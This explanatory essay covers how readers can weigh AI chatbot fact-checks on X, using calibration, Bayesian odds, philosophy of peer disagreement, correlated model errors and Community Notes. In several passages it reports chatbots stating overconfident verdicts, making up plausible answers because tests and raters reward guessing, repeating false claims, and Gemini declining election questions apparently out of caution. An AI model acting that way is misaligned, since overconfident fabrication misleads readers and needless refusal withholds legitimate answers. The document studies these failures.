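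A calibrated bot can still be useless. If half of all questioned posts are true, a bot that replies "50% likely to be true" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who already expected half to be true learns nothing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows more generally that a model that always states its overall accuracy has zero calibration error but gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence. The bot in the table is right 75% of the time. If it stated 75% for every answer, its calibration error would fall to zero, but readers could no longer tell which answers were more likely to be right. Its Brier score would get slightly worse, rising to 0.188, which is a good reason to look at both measures.

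### Calibrated overall, overconfident on politics

The bot's 100 answers at 80% confidence look perfectly calibrated, since exactly 80 are right. But suppose 60 of them were about sport, of which 54 were right (90%), and 40 were about politics, of which 26 were right (65%). The bot was underconfident about sport and overconfident about politics, and the errors cancelled out in the total. Within each topic, its confidence was off by an average of 12 points across the 100 answers. A reader who believed the "80%" on political claims would expect one wrong answer in five and get more than one in three.

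If crime counts as politics, the resident should read this bot's "80%" as about 65%. With only 40 answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 78%, so she can be fairly sure that the bot is overconfident on politics, but not sure by how much.

A chatbot's stated confidence can match its accuracy overall and still be too high for some groups of questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a February 2026 audit of six chatbots, reports accuracy of 89–91% on news from five of the BBC's regional services and 79% on news in Hindi. A chatbot that claimed 88% confidence throughout would be about right overall but nine points overconfident on the Hindi questions. The chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for news in other languages, which may partly explain the lower accuracy in Hindi.

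An overall calibration figure can also hide how well an AI's confidence matches its accuracy on rare events. Suppose Grok replied to the crime post "true, 80% sure", and testers had found its 80% answers calibrated on posts of which half were true. The resident thought the doubling about 9% likely after seeing the post. Because half the test posts were true, an 80% "true" multiplies the odds by four, so she should raise her estimate to about 28%, not 80%. She should go higher only if Grok had already allowed for how rarely crime doubles, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether it had.

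### What tests of stated confidence have found

On questions with settled answers, the confidence recent models state is quite a good guide to whether they are right. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions and had them give a confidence score with each answer. After one question was dropped because its answer was in dispute, Claude was right on 92% and DeepSeek on 91%, with calibration errors of about 5 and 3 points. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 94% of the time for Claude and 96% for DeepSeek. These figures are rough, because the two models made only 17 mistakes between them.

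The wording of the request also changed the scores. When asked in a separate step how likely each answer was to be right, DeepSeek gave an average confidence of only 78%. Rephrasing that question, or asking for the chance that the answer was wrong, changed the scores by four to eight points on average and moved 4–9% of answers across the 80% line. If the resident asks Grok for a percentage, she should treat 75% and 80% as the same reply.

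Results on fact-checking are worse. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that models were systematically overconfident when they stated their confidence in words. On a set of scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration error of 23.5 points, roughly the gap between claiming 95% confidence and being right 71% of the time. Combining the model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning cut the error to 12.9 points, but someone reading a reply on X can't see those probabilities.

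The test closest to a politically disputed subject is in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which asked models to predict how much confidence experts had attached to statements about the climate. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' label 48.7% of the time without web search and 89.3% with it. Search may have led it to the experts' own wording, in which case the higher figure measures how well it finds expert judgements rather than how well it weighs evidence. Finding them would still help a reader with climate claims, but nobody publishes such judgements for one city's crime rate.

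These fact-checking tests used models from 2025, and none covers Grok's replies on X. Testing those replies would also require a reliable standard to score them against. Meyer and colleagues had to correct their own marking first, because marking a right answer wrong makes a model look overconfident. This problem is much larger for disputed claims. Suppose a bot states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but the scorer relies on a fact-checker who is right 72% of the time, as estimated earlier. If their errors are independent, the two agree on about 68% of claims, so a perfectly calibrated bot appears 22 points overconfident.

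### Why most replies sound sure

Grok's public replies usually express confidence in words, if at all, and people don't agree on what the words mean. One reader may take "likely" as 60% and another as 85%. Testers can still check whether strongly worded answers are more accurate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). For two of Meta's Llama models the figures were 39% and 49%, and Llama's answers were about equally accurate however strongly it worded them, so a reader couldn't use the wording to judge accuracy. These models are old now, but they show that the link between wording and accuracy varies a great deal between models.

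Part of the reason may be the way developers test their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from OpenAI, compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who has no idea should always guess, because a guess on a true-or-false question earns half a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten widely used tests the team examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

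Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because a model still scores better on such a test by guessing when its search finds nothing useful, as in the resident's case in early January.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1) and should say "I don't know."

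*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn more reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

NewsGuard's audits fit this account. Desmarais (2025) reported in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* that NewsGuard found chatbots no longer declined to answer when they lacked information. NewsGuard (2025) found that the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The audits can't show that exam-style scoring caused the change, since companies altered much else about their chatbots that year.

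### Asking again

A reader who can't trust the stated confidence can ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. Full Fact did this every day in its ten-week benchmark. It tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. One of the benchmark's five criteria was consistency, meaning "materially the same answer to the same question over time" and under different wordings. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer.

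If Grok calls the crime post false on Sunday and true on Monday, and no new evidence has come out, at least one reply is wrong. The resident can't tell which, so she should return to roughly what she believed before she asked. But if the police published their table on Monday morning, she should give Monday's answer much more weight.

An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence, because a bot can repeat its mistakes. Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every trivia question three more times. Six of the 17 wrong answers, or 35%, came back identical all three times. Even if every right answer had also come back unchanged, this would have happened only about 2.8 times as often with right answers as with wrong ones. That would raise a reader's probability that an answer is right from 0.50 to 0.74 at most, and the real figure must be lower because some right answers surely varied. Agreement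 between repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less well than the models' initial stated confidence did.

If she tags Grok again in the same thread, the new reply may build on the old one. She would learn more by opening a new conversation in Grok's own tab and asking neutrally, perhaps once as "did violent crime double?" and once as "by how much did violent crime change?" If Grok answers "no" to one and "it rose 110%" to the other, she has good reason to ignore both answers.

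### "Mixed" and declined verdicts

One in five of Grok's verdicts in early 2026 was "mixed". That is probably a slight overcount, because the language model Wack and Warren used to sort the replies chose "mixed" more often than either human coder did. The category included any partial or non-committal answer. Under the crime post, "mixed" could mean that killings doubled but violent crime as a whole did not, that two sources conflict, or that the search found nothing solid. If only killings doubled, she should split the claim and believe the part the evidence supports. If sources conflict, she should look at them. If Grok found nothing solid, her credence should hardly move.

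She can't tell from the label which of these she is facing, and the label isn't a reliable sign that evidence is missing. In Wack and Warren's check, Perplexity's model couldn't settle 33 of the 200 "mixed" posts, compared with 23 of the 200 "true" ones and 22 of the 200 "false" ones. "Mixed" is also almost no evidence about the main point, because its likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

An uncertain answer from another bot can be strong evidence for or against a claim. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested the ChatGPT of that time on 20 true and 20 false headlines. ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones. Someone who saw "unsure" about a headline from that set should have raised their credence that it was true from 0.50 to about 0.87, though most people would probably have become more doubtful. The 0.87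 is very approximate because the numbers are so small, but the direction is fairly clear. It would be a mistake to draw the same inference from Grok's "mixed".

Grok gave no verdict on only 2.1% of posts, including those where it answered a different question. A chatbot can decline to answer for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks* (Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024) tested three chatbots with 100 questions about that year's British general election. ChatGPT and Perplexity generally answered, while Google's Gemini often declined. All three were asked about the same election, so Gemini's refusals probably reflected Google's caution about politics more than a lack of evidence.

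A bot that declined more often would be more accurate when it did answer, but it would also withhold some right answers. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) applies this trade-off to fact-checking. In the invented example of 200 answers, if the bot had declined whenever its confidence was only 60%, it would have answered 150 posts and got 81% right instead of 75%. It would have withheld 28 right answers along with 22 wrong ones.

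In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) thinks confidence is the wrong basis for this decision. He proposes that an AI system should assert or deny a claim in high-stakes matters, including public debate, only if it can show grounds that anyone can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined" and give the reason. Under his rule, a bot with a well-calibrated confidence of 95% still could not reply "false" without such grounds. In January the resident would get "Undetermined" with a note that the police had not published their figures, which would help her much more than a guess.

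Under the rule, an "Undetermined" verdict leaves out useful evidence for readers who think in probabilities, because a calibrated 95% is strong evidence even when the bot shows no grounds. A reply could avoid this by giving both the verdict and a likelihood, for example "undetermined until the police publish, but a doubling is unlikely". But Jülich is concerned with what a machine should publicly announce as settled, and for that purpose his rule seems right, because people who open the thread can't tell a calibrated 95% from an uncalibrated one.

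### A flat "false" from a bot of unknown calibration

The resident will usually get an unhedged "false" from a bot without knowing how well calibrated it is on crime claims. She should give the confident tone no weight and use the bot's accuracy record for verdicts of that kind. At the estimated 68% accuracy, "false" lowers her credence that crime doubled from 0.09 to about 0.04, and "definitely false" should lower it to the same value.

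A precise confidence figure needs evidence too. If Grok gave answers with a stated confidence of 99%, about 300 of them would have to be checked and all found correct to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that no more than 1% of such answers are wrong.

A hedge deserves slightly more attention than a confident tone, because developers train and test these systems in ways that favor confident answers. If the reply is "probably false", her probability that the post is true should end up between 0.04 and 0.09. It shouldn't go above 0.09, because even a weak reason to think the post is false doesn't make it more likely to be true. If she later finds that the bot's hedged verdicts are right as often as its confident ones, as with the Llama models, she should ignore the hedges too.

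## Weigh disagreement and agreement among sources

Grok's verdict is rarely the only opinion available. The resident may have formed her own view before she asked, another user may have tagged Perplexity's bot in the same thread, and a Community Note may appear under the post the next day. She has to decide which source to believe if they conflict, and how much their agreement should raise her confidence if they don't.

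### Disagreeing with an equally good judge

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement between two people with the same evidence. Suppose you and a friend both study the statistics on whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. You think she is as good a judge of such claims as you are, but she reaches the opposite conclusion. Conciliationists hold that you should move towards her view. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which holds that you should think you are no more likely to be right than she is.

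His main argument, which builds on work by David Christensen, uses a horse race. You see horse A win and your friend sees horse B win. If you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were right, the disagreement would be some evidence that you have better eyes. After a hundred such disagreements, you could conclude that you were a much better judge without ever checking a photo of a finish. That is absurd, because comparing your opinions with hers can't show whose are right.

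The man who wrote the crime post could make this mistake with Grok. Suppose he counts an error against it each time it rates one of his posts false. After twenty posts he is sure it is biased, though he has checked none of the claims. Bayes' rule allows a surprising verdict to lower trust in a bot, but only if the starting credence has support independent of the reasoning in dispute. The resident's credence of 0.05 came from 20 years in which crime never doubled. If the man's 95% credence comes from the same impressions that led him to write the post, he can't use it to judge the bot's answers.

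Philosophers with steadfast views think a person can sometimes reasonably keep a belief when a peer disagrees. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in a claim. You reach 0.2, but I misread the evidence and reach 0.8. On the equal weight view, we should both move to 0.5, even though you read the evidence correctly. The view also makes some bad beliefs too easy to justify. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but we misread it as supporting 0.7 and 0.9, we could count as reasonable just by averaging our credences to 0.8.

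Kelly thinks you should take your friend's conclusion into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof, but one colleague after another examines it and calls it unsound. She should become less confident even though she is right, because their verdicts are evidence that she has missed a mistake. Kelly's total evidence view, like Lackey's view, adds other people's conclusions to the original evidence, and either can outweigh the other. For example, if you work out that each diner owes $43 and a friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can dismiss his answer.

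Elga agrees about absurd answers, for a different reason. His rule depends on how likely you thought you were, before working through the issue, to be right in this kind of disagreement. Before doing the sum, you would expect that if a friend's answer struck you as insane, the friend had probably made the mistake.

According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, conciliatory views have had a largely negative reception since then. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so a philosopher who follows it has to become less confident in it. That is a problem for the view as a universal rule, but it doesn't affect the argument about the horse race.

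Kelly is more convincing about what makes a belief reasonable, but his view is harder to apply, since people who read the evidence badly often feel as sure as people who read it well. If the resident's opinion depends on a difficult judgement that she can't check, Elga's advice is safer. If it depends on a police table and one subtraction, under both views she can keep it when Grok disagrees.

### When a bot is as good a judge as the reader

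Elga counts someone as your peer on a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken in a disagreement about it. This definition can apply to a bot because it depends only on error rates. Kelly (2006) has a stricter definition, which requires peers to be equal in virtues such as intelligence and honesty, and in their exposure to the evidence and arguments, so Grok would seldom qualify.

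Elga's test uses the same arithmetic as the track-record argument for preemption. If Grok is right an estimated 68% of the time, the resident is right 60% of the time on claims about her city, and their errors are independent, she is right in about 41% of their disagreements.

| Kind of claim | How often she is right | Her chance of being right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Something she saw on her own street | 95% | 90% |
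| Crime in her city | 60% | 41% |
| A subject on which she can only guess | 50% | 32% |

All of these figures except the 68% are invented, but they show that Grok can be less reliable than she is on one claim and more reliable on the next.

The two may also have different evidence. If she has read the police table and the reply cites nothing, they probably disagree because of the table, not because of anybody's judgement. She will learn more by posting the table in the thread and asking again than by comparing error rates.

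Political disagreements are more complicated. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who are political opposites and disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it, and the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to change her view.

This doesn't entitle a partisan to ignore every bot that has contradicted him on politics. The person who wrote the crime post can check how often Grok is right about similar claims that have been settled, which gives him independent grounds for deciding how far to trust it on the number of crimes. He may have no such grounds on whether the mayor is to blame, because his view of Grok's judgement there will depend on the political opinions in dispute.

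The poster's stake in the claim also weakens his right to discount Grok's verdict. Elga says that if you know your friend thinks poorly in hot weather, you should trust yourself more when you disagree on a hot day. The same rule can count against you, since someone who dislikes the mayor should expect to misjudge claims about the mayor more often than other claims. Kelly reaches a similar result by comparing evidence of your own fallibility to knowing that you are drunk. If the poster's accuracy falls from 60% to 45% on this subject, his chance of being right when he and Grok disagree falls from 41% to 28%. Grok's owner may have a stake too. If that cut Grok's accuracy to 55%, the poster's chance would return to about 40%, but he needs some reason to think that the owner's interest favours Grok's verdict.

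### How often two bots differ

The February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?* compares Grok's and Perplexity's ratings of posts that both rated on X in 2025. The bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On the remaining 33.8%, they must have disagreed more mildly, with at least one giving a rating in between.

In 2026, Wack and Warren found what looks like much closer agreement. Perplexity's search model confirmed 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But these percentages leave out the posts that Grok rated "mixed" and those that Perplexity couldn't settle. The researchers also told Perplexity to judge only the central claim and to overlook rounded figures and missing context, which removes many reasons to rate a post somewhere between true and false.

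Their published counts allow a fairer comparison. If "mixed" and "can't determine" count as one middle rating, and each of Grok's verdicts is weighted by its share of the full sample, the two systems agree on about 61% of posts and flatly contradict each other on about 13%. The two studies therefore have nearly the same rate of flat contradiction, and the difference in rating scales explains most of the gap in agreement.

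Differences in samples and dates may explain the rest. The 2025 figure covers only posts that both bots rated, and users may be more likely to ask a second bot when the first answer has started an argument. Wack and Warren sampled sincere-looking requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and they queried Perplexity's model directly instead of using its public account on X. Both companies have also updated their systems since 2025.

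The resident is most likely to compare two clear verdicts. In the 2026 sample, Perplexity gave a clear answer on 355 of the "true" and "false" verdicts and contradicted 64 of them (18%).

### Bots against Community Notes

Bots contradict Community Notes slightly more often than they contradict each other. Renault's team found that the bots rated 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had deemed misleading as true, as Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*. Wack and Warren's data give a similar figure. Among posts with a displayed note and a clear verdict from Grok, Grok rated 152 true and about 650 false, so it contradicted the note's label on about 19%.

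Some of these conflicts are only apparent, as the notes about framing and missing context showed. Wack and Warren used Claude to sort the 171 displayed notes on those 152 posts by what they objected to:

| What the note objected to | Notes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The central claim is false | 98 | 57.3% |
| Framing or implication | 35 | 20.5% |
| Missing context | 11 | 6.4% |
| The claim was accurate but is now out of date | 10 | 5.8% |
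| A side detail | 8 | 4.7% |
| Other, or no category | 9 | 5.3% |

The four middle rows make up the 37.4% of notes that didn't dispute the central claim. These notes appeared on 58 posts, and one of them granted that "the core story is true". No human checked Claude's sorting, so the shares are approximate. Without those 58 posts, Grok and the notes conflict about the facts on roughly 12% of the posts in the comparison, close to the rate for the two bots.

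If a displayed note says the central claim is false and Grok says it is true, the note usually deserves more weight, because people who tend to disagree with each other have rated it helpful and its writer often had more time. Bobek and colleagues found that users typically asked Grok to verify a post about six hours after it went up, and that the first helpful note typically appeared about 15 hours after that. In Wack and Warren's sample, 82.7% of displayed notes appeared within a day of the first question to Grok. A reader who comes back the next day will therefore see most of the notes that ever appear, though most posts never get one.

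A draft note doesn't deserve the same weight. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly claimed MSNBC's footage of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

Notes are also becoming less independent of AI. Eight AI bots wrote about 10% of them in November 2025, according to CJR. Indicator reported that the AI share of "helpful" notes then rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January. Indicator also describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that requests for notes, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. If Grok caused that fall, readers are losing an independent check on it as they rely on it more.

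### What a second verdict adds

Suppose the resident starts at a credence of 0.50 that the post is false, and two bots each have the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example (75% against 25%). If the bots' errors are independent and both reply "false", she multiplies the ratios to get odds of 9 to 1, or a credence of 0.90. If one replies "false" and the other "true", the ratios cancel and her credence stays at 0.50.

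Now suppose the second bot simply repeats the first half of the time and otherwise judges for itself. Once the first has said "false", the second says "false" of a false claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, and of a true claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The combined ratio is

(0.75 × 0.875) / (0.25 × 0.625) = 4.2,

which gives a credence of 0.81. One bot alone would have taken her to 0.75, so the second adds much less than it seems to. The table extends this to five bots that all say "false", where each of the other four has the same chance of repeating the first.

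| Chance that a later bot repeats the first | Credence after two agree | Credence after five agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When two equally good bots disagree about a claim, a reader should keep the credence she had before she asked, even if it was not 0.50. The resident began at 0.09 that crime had doubled, so after one "true" and one "false" she should still be at 0.09. Repetition matters more if both bots say "true". Her credence should rise to 0.47 if the verdicts are independent, but only to 0.29 if the second bot repeats the first bot's verdict half the time.

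### Models that make the same mistakes

AI models can make the same mistakes without copying each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Asking the two strongest models is therefore a poor way to get independent opinions.

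Two bots that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim always give the same wrong answer, so it matters how often they are wrong about the same claims. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A fact-checking bot does something similar when it compares a post with a source.

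The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* models with average correlation *φ*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of independent models above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors were independent. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best model was right 84.2% of the time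 and the majority 77.7%.

Human readers also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings. The models had no web search and did not include Grok. They are also older than current models, but Kim and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect more accurate models to be more independent.

Kohli's correlation can be used directly in the repeated-source calculation, where the chance of repeating equals the correlation between the two bots' errors. At the average correlation of 0.391, two "false" verdicts would raise the resident's credence from 0.50 to about 0.82. Correlations between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which would give credences from 0.86 down to 0.79.

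Shared errors also make it hard to infer accuracy from agreement between bots. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok and Perplexity agreed 82% of the time when both gave a clear verdict. Assuming the two are equally accurate, each is right 90% of the time if their errors are independent, 82% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39, and only about 66% if the correlation is 0.6. Likewise, when Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

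### Several bots and one article

In the extreme case, every bot has read the same article. Suppose a newspaper's story about the crime figures has an 80% chance of being right, and each bot has a 95% chance of reporting correctly what the story says. One "false" verdict raises a reader's probability that the claim is false from 0.50 to 0.77, a second raises it to 0.80, and ten more would leave it there. The agreement makes her almost certain that the bots have read the story correctly, but it gives her no further evidence that the story is right.

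Kelly writes that numbers "mean little in the absence of independence". A guru and his followers are an extreme case, and Kelly also gives a milder one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen didn't think this was an accident, since students tend to find their own teachers' reasons persuasive.

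Bots can also agree because people asked them the same question. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a post that Grok endorsed. Another user then asked Perplexity, which also found it true. When somebody reworded the question, Perplexity's answer changed, and a more detailed prompt revealed that the survey figures behind the post might not support a direct comparison between the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Neither bot had checked at first whether the comparison was fair.

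The resident can check for overlap by opening the links. If Grok, Perplexity and a Community Note all cite the same newspaper story, and the story quotes the police table, her only source for the number of crimes is the police department. A source that counts violence differently, such as hospital admissions, would add more evidence than a fourth bot would. When replies cite nothing, as most do, she can't see how far their sources overlap. The 50% row of the table is then a reasonable guess, slightly more cautious than Kohli's average.

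## Decide whether to accept, check further or share

A reader who is 75% sure that the crime post is false can scroll on, look up the figures, tell a neighbour or repost Grok's verdict under her own name. How sure she needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### How sure you need to be

Say that sharing a correct verdict does one unit of good, sharing a wrong one does *c* units of harm, and saying nothing does neither. If the reader has a credence of *p* that the verdict is right, sharing it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive when

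*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If sharing a falsehood would do four times as much harm as sharing a truth would do good, she should share the claim only if her probability that it is true is above 0.80. For a public accusation that would do 19 times as much harm if false as good if true, the threshold is 0.95. These multiples are judgements about who would be hurt and how badly, and careful people could disagree about them.

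If the same stakes apply to reposting the original claim as true, she also needs a credence above 0.80 that it is true. Between 0.20 and 0.80, she should share neither the post nor the verdict, and can either check further or leave the subject alone.

The threshold for sharing is lower if staying silent may also do harm, for instance because the rumour is frightening parents into keeping their children indoors. If leaving it uncorrected does three units of harm, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.50. A hedge may also lower the threshold. If "Grok rates this false, but I haven't checked" does only half as much harm when wrong as an unhedged post, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.67. But that benefit is lost if someone reposts a screenshot of the verdict without the hedge, which anyone can do.

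### Reposting makes the claim yours

Few people see Grok's reply on its own. In the sample that Bobek and colleagues collected, the median reply got 44 views and no reposts. If 400 people see the resident's repost, about nine in ten of the verdict's readers will have got it from her. Since nobody vouches for the reply itself, she is also the first person they can hold responsible for it. Pointing to Grok would be a poor defence because, according to Alt News, Grok's own output has described it as not fully dependable as a standalone source.

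People can also overstate a verdict when they share it. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes Grok's replies to users who asked about photographs of National Guard troops. One reply claimed that a reverse image search could not find the exact source. A user posted a screenshot of it with the words "You're sharing fake photos", although failing to find a photo's source doesn't show that it is fake. Another reply dated the pictures to the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, and an influencer cited a ChatGPT analysis that made the same mistake. PolitiFact found that the chatbots were wrong.

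Waiting a day before reposting Grok's verdict sometimes helps too, because displayed Community Notes usually appear after somebody has already asked Grok.

### The crime post, step by step

A man who has just moved to the city opens the thread. He doesn't know how often crime doubles there, so he starts with a probability of 0.50. He would repost the verdict only if his confidence in it were above 0.80.

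| Step | Effect on the odds that the post is false | Credence that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Before he reads the reply | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Grok rates the post "false" | × 3 | 0.75 |
| He allows a 30% chance that something steered the reply towards "false" | × 1.74 instead of × 3 | 0.63 |
| Another company's bot also says "false", but repeats the first half the time | × 1.4 | 0.71 |
| He opens the cited crime figures, which are five times likelier if the post is false | × 5 | 0.92 |

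Opening the figures was the most efficient check. It took a minute or two, about as long as asking the second bot, but multiplied the odds by 5 instead of 1.4. The factor of 5 is cautious because it is meant for figures that match the post only roughly, such as totals for the first nine months of the year. The complete police table in the earlier example had a ratio of 47.5.

Consulting the second bot could not have changed what he did. If it had returned "true", his credence would have dropped to 0.37, and he would still have shared neither the post nor the verdict. If he had gone straight from Grok's reply to the figures, he would have reached 0.90.

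If both bots based their verdicts on the figures he opened, those verdicts add no evidence beyond the figures, and his confidence should be 0.83. That is still high enough for him to share the correction, though by a smaller margin.

Whether a check is worth the trouble can also be calculated. Suppose the figures would show a small rise 90% of the time if the post is false and 18% of the time if it is true. Starting from Grok's steered verdict, he opens them and shares only if they show a small rise. On average this is worth

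0.635 × 0.90 − 4 × 0.365 × 0.18 ≈ 0.31

of what he would gain by sharing a truth. Sharing without checking would lose him about 0.83. So he should check unless opening the link costs him more than about a third of what he would gain.

The resident, who knows that doublings are rare, was 0.91 confident that the post was wrong before she tagged the bot. That is already enough for a repost saying that the post is probably wrong. Accusing the poster by name requires 0.95, and Grok's verdict, with the same allowance for steering, leaves her just short of that. The figures alone would take her to 0.98.

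Most of Grok's replies give no identifiable source, so a reader who wants to check the figures has to find the table herself. Readers also make mistakes with data. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), participants used an automatic checker to help them check claims in data-driven articles. They judged 42 of 45 sound claims correctly but only 15 of 29 misleading ones, and the checker caught 12 of those 29. These numbers are small, but they imply that readers were at least seven times as likely to call a claim misleading when it was misleading as when it was sound. They were only about twice as likely to find nothing wrong when a claim was sound as when it was misleading. So a table that plainly contradicts the post deserves a lot of weight, much more than a quick look that turns up no problem.

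### Believing a wrong verdict

In the survey experiment from *@Grok Is This True?*, reading AI fact-checks improved people's beliefs on average, about as much as professional fact-checks do. But people can still believe a wrong verdict or ignore a right one. If a bot is right 68% of the time, someone who follows all of its verdicts believes 32 wrong ones in every 100, while someone who ignores them all misses 68 right ones.

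*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments, with 705 people in total, that measured both errors. Each participant rated eight political headlines for trust on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about them, and rated them again. The researchers built one bot to search left-leaning outlets and reflect left-leaning views, and another to do the same on the right. Both could search the web and had to open with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The table shows the average change in trust.

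| Headline and verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot says "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, bot says "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, bot says "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, bot says "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, bot says "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

An incorrect "False" verdict lowered participants' trust in a headline at least as much as a correct one did, perhaps because they trusted true headlines more to begin with. An incorrect "True" verdict had at most half the effect of a correct one, so participants did resist some errors.

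Following a wrong answer can be reasonable. The bots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the bot and the kind of headline, so participants who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones did well to follow them. Their response to "Unverifiable" is harder to defend. That label lowered trust in three of the four cases, although a bot that has found nothing either way gives readers little reason to trust a headline less. Not all of those drops were statistically significant.

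An older study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found worse results. DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 headlines, some with fact-checks by the ChatGPT of the time. They measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's left it roughly unchanged. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.

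Most of the difference probably comes from the bots. The old ChatGPT had no web search and called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true. DeVerna and colleagues' participants also saw only fixed answers, whereas the 2026 participants could question the bot as much as they liked. The earlier experiment is now mainly evidence of how a weak fact-checker affects its readers.

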